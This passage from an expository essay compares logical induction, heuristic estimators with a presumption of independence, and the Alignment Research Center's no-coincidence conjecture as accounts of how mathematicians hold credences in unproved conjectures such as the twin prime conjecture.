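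This formalizes the habit of trusting a model because of its record. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar comparison with Hardy and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many formulas without proofs. As Hardy verified more of them, he had reason to trust the later ones before he could check them. The corresponding theorem is that if a program can quickly write out a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs come much later. It applies only when every claim is provable. If instead a source is right nine times out of ten and nobody can efficiently spot the errors, a logical inductor should give each of its claims a probability of about 0.90.

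However, a trader's winnings do not show which other questions its method can be trusted on. A trader using Cramér's model would have made a large profit on typical gaps between primes, and could then have bet it on the model's doubtful constant for the largest gaps. Another trader might use Maier's theorem to bet against that constant, but no payment would show which of them was right, because no finite table settles a claim about all large gaps. The market also needs a supply of models. A mathematician has to invent a model like Cramér's, whereas the algorithm goes through all efficient strategies in some order, so it is guaranteed to reach one based on that model eventually.

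### Why a price can stay below 1 after every case checks out

No logical inductor satisfies Gaifman inductivity, the requirement that credence in every true universal statement approach 1 as its instances are verified.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is the claim that no proof from these axioms ends in a contradiction. This is a universal statement, since one can check each possible proof. If it is true, Gödel's theorem implies that the axioms cannot prove it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" tends to 1. But the price of the general statement tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this value need not be high.

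The price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" cannot tend to 0, because a trader could then exploit the market. The trader starts with a dollar and spends at most 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, at most 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would acquire an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar in total. Since no theorem ever rules out the inconsistency, some assignment of truth values compatible with everything proved so far would always make each share worth a dollar.

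Logicians can explain why every instance is nearly certain while the general claim is not. The axioms of arithmetic also describe structures that contain extra, "nonstandard" numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. The remaining probability belongs to structures in which one of these extra numbers is a counterexample. A mathematician who says that Goldbach's conjecture holds for every even number means the ordinary ones, so she and the logical inductor are assessing slightly different claims, and checking more ordinary numbers could never remove the difference.

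No other computable method could fully repair this. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable procedure can converge to credences that satisfy Gaifman's requirement, meet a very weak standard of coherence, and avoid 0 and 1 for statements that are neither provable nor refutable. Full coherence and Gaifman's requirement are together incompatible with computability, even without the condition on 0 and 1.

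The conflict is easiest to see if the requirement covers every statement that begins with "for every number", including the twin prime conjecture in the form "for every N, there is a pair beyond N". If the conjecture is true, a search can verify each instance, so credence in it must approach 1. If it is false, then for some N the universal statement "no pair lies beyond N" is true. Credence in that statement must approach 1, so credence in the conjecture goes to 0. The same argument, repeated for statements with more and more alternations of "for every" and "there is", shows that the limiting credences would match the truth about all of arithmetic. A computable sequence of prices with this property would let us define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

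Mathematicians treat some universal statements as practically certain on the strength of checked cases and a random model, and would be surprised to learn that their credence should stop short of certainty. Logical induction disagrees with them only about statements that are true and unprovable, since its credence in any theorem tends to 1. Even for the unprovable statements, the general bound that Garrabrant and colleagues prove requires only a tiny gap. The credence must stay below 1 by at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where C is a fixed constant and k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes the statement. With k = 100, the factor 2⁻ᵏ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and no mathematician could tell a gap of that size from certainty.

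But the theory does not require the gap to be tiny. The limiting price of a true and unprovable conjecture could be 0.999 or 0.2, and both would satisfy the criterion. Mathematicians have a stronger norm, at least for conjectures like Goldbach's whose margin keeps growing. Because of the history of Li(x) and π(x), they do not apply it to every pattern without known exceptions. The theory at least avoids the zero that Laplace's rule produced, because a logical inductor's limiting price for a statement is 0 only if the axioms refute it.

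### Statements about infinitely many cases

Truth and provability can differ in more ways for the twin prime conjecture than for Goldbach's conjecture, because the twin prime conjecture could be false even if the axioms cannot refute it.

Suppose there are infinitely many twin primes. Then "there is a pair beyond Ack(n, n)" is true for every n, and a long enough search would prove it. By the theorem about provable sequences, its price on day n tends to 1 as n grows, long before any search could find the pair. This resembles number theorists' confidence that twin primes continue far beyond their tables. Now suppose the pairs stop. Then a search for another pair never ends, and the price of "the search succeeds within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f. But if the axioms cannot prove that the search never ends, the price of "the search succeeds eventually" may stay well above 0.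 If the axioms do not decide the twin prime conjecture, its price can converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, whether the conjecture is true or false.

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences that can be neither verified nor falsified, because it fails to relate a claim about a particular number to the claim that some number has the same property. This is partly unfair. The axioms prove that if 11 begins a twin prime pair, then some number does, so in the limit the general claim is assigned at least the probability of the particular one. The theory lacks the converse link, in which the probability that some number has a property comes entirely from the particular numbers that might have it. That link is another form of Gaifman's requirement, so Sawin and Demski's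 result limits how far anyone could add it.

Paying out on what has happened so far might seem simpler, but it can reward false claims. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of the claim that some number is at least as large as every other. The claim is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any limit t, because t is the largest of them. The claim that there is a last twin prime pair raises the same problem, since any finite table that contains a pair has a last one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no computable payout can converge to $1 on every true sentence and $0 on every false one, once the sentences include those with four alternating quantifiers ("for every" and "there is").

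Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose replacing the payout with a game. Someone who holds a share in the twin prime conjecture must let an opponent choose any finite set of starting points. The holder then names a finite set of candidates, aiming to include a pair of twin primes beyond each starting point, and a calculation decides who wins the dollar. This settles the bet, but it rewards the ability to name examples rather than belief in the conjecture. A number theorist may be sure that there are twin primes beyond 10^(10¹⁰⁰) but unable to name any, so she would pay little for a share in a conjecture she considers almost certain. They accept that traders in this market need not push prices to their own probabilities, and connect the proposal with constructivism, the view that a claim of existence requires a way to produce an example.

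Number theorists instead base their confidence on a sum that diverges. A trader could follow this Borel–Cantelli rule by buying the statements that the sum predicts are true and selling the others, but it would get paid only when somebody proved or refuted a statement. Proofs and refutations of claims about infinitely many cases come slowly, and the claims people manage to prove may not be typical.

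Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's objection to the role of axioms seems more serious. A logical inductor takes its theorems from a chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and the framework does not explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would prefer an account in which we believe a formal theory because relying on it makes money. Garrabrant and colleagues can partly answer this objection. If one starts with no arithmetical axioms and then conditions the prices on Peano arithmetic, the result is still a logical inductor. Prices also come to reflect the consistency of stronger theories, such as set theory, for proofs of any computable length. But these results concern what to do with a set of axioms, or whether it contradicts itself. They leave open whether its theorems are true, which is what a mathematician usually wants to know.

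### Any price for the Riemann hypothesis today

The logical induction criterion offers no grounds for criticizing a particular credence, such as a price of 0.01 for the Riemann hypothesis today. If you change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, in any way, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on the 23rd day to 0. You could also set the price of the Riemann hypothesis to 0.99 or 0.01 for the next thousand years, or give both the hypothesis and its negation a price of 1. The criterion allows this because a trader could profit from such mistakes only a finite number of times, and exploitation requires unlimited profit.

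Waiting for the limit is impractical because convergence may take arbitrarily long, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the bounds on it as uncomputable. Their algorithm produces definite prices each day, but these depend on the order in which it lists the traders and how much money it gives each. The theory gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

Mathematicians, by contrast, often criticize present credences. Farmer answered the doubts about the Riemann hypothesis one by one, and Jaynes corrected a single calculation about Neptune. Both made claims about how much some evidence should count now, and the logical induction criterion has no counterpart to such claims.

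One can reasonably defend a standard that applies only in the limit. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the right value as the data increase. Consistency also permits any answer from a finite sample, but statisticians find it useful because it rules out methods that would never learn. Similarly, if the digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, logical induction rules out always giving probability 9/10 to the next digit being a 7 before calculating it. Good's revised axiom allowed that policy. Logical induction still permits a probability of 9/10 that the millionth digit is a 7, because it doesn't constrain the probability given to any single digit.

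Nobody has proved that number theorists' credences will be accurate by any particular date either, and the long success of Mertens's conjecture in computations shows how much evidence can support a false conjecture. Ordinary probability theory also lets a person give almost any credence to an undecided hypothesis by starting from a suitable prior. But it requires the credences in the hypothesis and its negation to add up to 1 at all times, while the logical induction criterion requires this only in the limit. Bayesian priors are therefore a precedent for allowing a credence of 0.01, but not for allowing credences to be incoherent for a thousand years.

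### Old evidence, explanation and the choice of problem

Garrabrant and colleagues judge that logical induction meets 12 of their 17 requirements. They list three as unmet (Gaifman inductivity, efficient computation and choosing sensibly what to think about) and call the other two interesting but unclear.

One of the unclear requirements is the use of old evidence. For example, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions well before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still counted the fact strongly in the new theory's favour. Euler was similarly encouraged when his method reproduced Leibniz's known series. Logical induction can at least represent what Euler learned, because the statement "this method gives Leibniz's sum" can have a price below 1 until someone does the derivation. It is harder to say what happens to a new strategy that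 would have predicted old theorems well, since it made no bets on them and so earned nothing. Another trader might build up its own record by backing any new hypothesis that fits known results. If so, a logical inductor could learn to give credit for old evidence without any axiom that requires it.

The other unclear requirement concerns questions about impossible situations. A number theorist can say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Such answers matter for Pólya's patterns, because how strongly Zhang's theorem supports the twin prime conjecture depends on how likely bounded gaps would be if the conjecture were false. Conditional prices can represent this likelihood while the price of the conjecture's negation is above 0. Once that price reaches 0, the definition sets every price conditional on the negation to 1, so these prices no longer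 distinguish likely consequences from unlikely ones.

Explanation is not on the list. A trader could favour conjectures that would explain known facts, and this would fit Lange's view that mathematicians learn from experience which explanations to expect. But the trader would have to recognize a good explanation efficiently, and nobody knows how to program that. The market's prices also come without explanations. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open the problem of finding a more principled account of how single inferences should change probabilities. If the price of the twin prime conjecture rose after Zhang's theorem, the increase would be the combined effect of a great many strategies, so a mathematician who wanted to know whether it was too large would have little to examine.

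Savage's complaint about the effort of thinking also applies to logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences without deciding which of them deserve more calculation. Mathematicians use credences largely to make that decision, as the French Academy did with papers on squaring the circle. A number theorist planning her next ten years of work has to weigh the chance that a conjecture is true, the chance that she can prove it, and the value of a proof. A logical inductor could in principle estimate the first two. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the decision about what to work on to some further theory, and they do not intend their algorithm for practical use.

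## Estimating under a presumption of independence

A number theorist who learns the random-model argument for twin primes can become confident in the conjecture the same day, but a logical inductor need not respond to the argument until traders that use similar arguments have made money on other questions. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a procedure that takes heuristic arguments as input, as a proof checker takes proofs, and immediately returns a best guess.

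The arguments they have in mind share one step. Someone who has estimates for two quantities X and Y, but knows nothing about how they are related, estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. It treats X and Y as independent until someone gives an argument that they are correlated, and then the estimate changes. If X and Y are events, the default estimate of the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. Number theorists use an informal version of the presumption when they assume that there is no hidden conspiracy among the primes.

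The proposed heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a number, even if the set is empty. A proof checker, by contrast, returns no result until it receives a valid proof. The estimator takes a set because no heuristic argument is final. If Alice has a reason to think a statement true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator has to combine both reasons.

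### A first estimate and its revisions

A boolean circuit calculates an output bit from input bits by simple operations. AND gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. Suppose a, b and c are random bits, and a circuit calculates

- s = a XOR c
- left = s AND (a OR b)
- right = s AND (b OR c)
- output = left XOR right.

With no arguments, the estimator treats the inputs to every operation as independent. Under that assumption, s is 1 half the time and each OR is 1 three quarters of the time, so left and right are each 1 with probability 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so its estimated probability of being 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

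Someone then points out that left and right both depend on s. When s is 0, both are 0 and so is the output. When s is 1, the output is 1 if exactly one OR is 1, which has probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 if the ORs are independent. Averaging the two cases lowers the estimate to 3/16, or about 0.19.

A further argument is that when s is 1, exactly one of a and c is 1. One OR is then 1, and the other is 1 only if b is, so the output is 1 half the time. This raises the estimate to 1/4, which is exact. The first and last figures match an example by Christiano and colleagues.

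They also apply the method to Fermat's equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, with a ≥ b. For each a, they presume that being of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and being a fourth power are independent properties of the numbers between a⁴ and 2a⁴. They then revise the result step by step.

| Consideration | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
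| Dividing out a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near a⁴ than near 2a⁴ | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

The check at a = 6 is short, because the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴, and 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power. Some later revisions raise the estimate and others lower it, although every argument is sound and the right answer is 0. Checking more small cases reduces the estimate much faster. After a modest number of these checks, Christiano and colleagues reach 99.99% confidence that there are no solutions for any exponent above 3.

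For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, and predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is that the cases are not independent, because an identity turns any solution into a larger one. Closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, which lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

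An estimator's output is therefore not yet a credence. Christiano and colleagues say that the probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility that somebody will notice a new correlation. Their argument gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1 in this sense. A number theorist still has to add her own doubt about undiscovered structure, as she does with the figure exp(−10¹⁵) for Goldbach's conjecture, and the estimator does not determine how much to add.

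### Valid arguments and spurious ones

Christiano and colleagues list six conditions for a good estimator:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate for 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate for X plus three times the estimate for Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate for X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments people add.
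- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate for XY is the product of the estimates for X and Y.

Two of these are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "connects". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that meets all six. Even linearity rules out some natural ideas, such as taking the midpoint between the best proved bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and their definitions are too complicated for us to prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each at 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2, but linearity requires them to add up to 1.

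The central open problem is to find an estimator that accepts as many intuitively valid arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones. Christiano and colleagues say that an estimator accepts an argument for the value μ if, once it has a formal version of the argument, its estimate stays close to μ even when an adversary adds other arguments. The number of twin primes up to some large N is a suitable test. An argument that moved the estimate far from the Hardy–Littlewood value would probably be spurious, because a genuine one would be a major discovery. Anyone could write the known answers into an estimator, so Christiano and colleagues would test it on examples that its designer had not seen. Number theory can supply many of these if Christiano is right that most of its open problems have intuitively valid arguments.

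Repairing Cramér's model by adding any proved fact about the primes, and then treating the primes as a random set with that property, lets in spurious arguments. Christiano and colleagues point out that this permits arbitrary conclusions. For example, let T be the true statement that 2 is the only even prime below ten million, and let F be the false statement that there are no twin primes between one and two million. Since T is a theorem, so is "T or F". In Cramér's random set, F has a probability of very roughly e^(−5,000), while T has a probability below e^(−330,000). Almost all random sets that satisfy "T or F" therefore satisfy F, and the repaired model predicts no twin primes in a range that contains thousands. Adding T as a separate fact corrects this, but replacing T in "T or F" with another true statement that the model makes improbable brings the error back. A number theorist would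 dismiss "T or F" as contrived, but it is difficult to write down a general rule that does the same.

Valid arguments can also mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can exploit this, and letting an opponent reply does not always prevent it. One example is the infinite sum of f(x)/x^(2/3), where f(x) is 2 for a random third of the numbers x and −1 for the rest. The sum is almost certainly finite, but if two debaters take turns revealing terms, the one arguing for a high total gains more per turn, and the estimate grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues think that only badly behaved quantities have this problem, and say that their goal would be impossible if ordinary ones had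 it too.

### Cumulant propagation

Their best candidate estimates the average output of a circuit of additions and multiplications whose inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).

The crudest method tracks only averages. For (x + y)(1 + y), it multiplies the averages of the two factors, 0 and 1, and gets 0. The true average is 1, because both factors contain y and the average of y² is 1. A method that also tracks covariances corrects this error by adding the covariance of x + y and 1 + y, which is 1. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

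Cumulants continue the series. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the covariance. The third is the part of a three-way average that averages and covariances leave unexplained:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit one operation at a time, calculates the cumulants on a chosen list, and sets all others to zero. An argument is a list of cumulants worth tracking. Combining arguments means merging their lists, so the order of the arguments and any repetition among them make no difference.

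The method fails because the zeros can contradict the cumulants it does track. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the covariance of X with Z is not on the list, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

A square cannot have a negative average, so this estimate breaks the condition about proofs, the only one of the six that cumulant propagation fails. If X and Z are connected only through Y, a good repair is to set their covariance to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would discard information, and a simple version of this would also break linearity.

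### How the approach differs from logical induction

Logical induction has a general algorithm and proofs of what it achieves in the limit, while heuristic estimation has no general construction and no comparable guarantee. Heuristic estimation is meant to produce a reasoned estimate now. In the circuit example, one can see which argument changed the estimate and by how much, which one can't see from a logical inductor's price for the twin prime conjecture.

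The two approaches also treat checked cases differently. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with numbers up to 2³⁰, scoring each as 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them at random and the scores add up to −40. Ordinary sampling estimates the average score as −40/1,000 = −0.04. Under the presumption that the scores are independent with average 0, the checked scores give no information about the unchecked ones, which are still estimated at 0. The estimated average is then −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. This second estimate is better here because the true average is far closer to 0 than to −0.04.

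But an estimator of this kind would gain little from the Goldbach computations, beyond ruling out counterexamples among the numbers checked. Mathematicians and logical inductors also use checked cases to test how well a model predicts. Christiano and colleagues accept that such evidence can outweigh a heuristic argument. They would stop betting on more twin primes if the tables showed none past some point. They chose to isolate deductive reasoning because they thought it simpler and less explored. The approaches are compatible, since one of a logical inductor's traders could bet according to a heuristic estimator.

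*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors have a similar property, since in the limit their current prices match their expected later prices.

### Must a large coincidence have a reason?

If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could find a proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version for reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

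If such a circuit has 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit acts like a random shuffle, each of these has about one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is therefore 1,024, and the chance of none is about e^(−1,024). Some circuits still produce none, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

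The conjecture is that every such circuit has the surprising property for a reason that fits into a short piece of advice. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast program for checking advice about a circuit. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts some advice whose length is at most polynomial in the circuit's size, but for 99% of random circuits it accepts none.

The program is allowed to make mistakes on the remaining circuits, and it can't avoid them. If a circuit leaves the first third of its bits alone and scrambles the others, the chance that it has the property is about 1/e, or 37%. The program must accept such a circuit when advice points this out, since some of these circuits do have the property, so it also accepts some that don't. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP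 implies that every unsolvable search problem of a certain kind has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

The Alignment Research Center's earlier attempts to state the conjecture failed. One concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a program could pass that test without advice by trying a few inputs. The current version might have a similar loophole. If the conjecture is true, the Center expects it to be unprovable from the usual axioms, because ruling out a circuit that has the property by luck seems impossible. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies stronger ones.

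Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, explains that small coincidences don't need a reason. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possible coincidences, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur. By the same reasoning, McKay's first match for the monster group could have been luck, since it was one of many possible matches that somebody might have noticed.

The consistency of strong axiom systems may be an exception to the principle. Someone who presumes that each of infinitely many proofs has an independent chance of reaching a contradiction will conclude that the axioms are almost certainly inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues sketch arguments that might overturn this conclusion, but they think it is too early to judge the arguments without a working estimator.

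### Results for random networks

The authors want to analyse neural networks, whose behaviour they expect to be too complicated for formal proof. Testing on examples can miss failures that are very rare or occur only in new situations. They hope to estimate how likely such failures are by using heuristic arguments about a network's internal structure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, an estimator given a suitable explanation of a system's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same running time. The first wording allowed the explanation to state the answer, so the revised wording requires good answers, on average, to randomly chosen questions about the system.

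The Alignment Research Center reported success on several problems with randomly chosen parts, including estimating how often a random direction lies on the positive side of each of many random planes, and estimating the average output of a neural network with random weights. For networks, it used a form of cumulant propagation that was competitive with sampling in experiments, but it had only a sketch of a proof. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling.

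Training makes the problem harder. Even when training changes only the last layer of a two-layer network, the Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work, because it may drop the largest cumulants. The problem was also unsolved for random recurrent networks, which use the same weights repeatedly.

Estimators for random networks need no advice, because these networks have no special structure to point out. In its later overview, the Alignment Research Center admits that its researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator uses structure that somebody has identified, and says that continued failure to understand one could be a "huge red flag". Number theorists identify and use structure whenever they correct a random model for divisibility by small primes.
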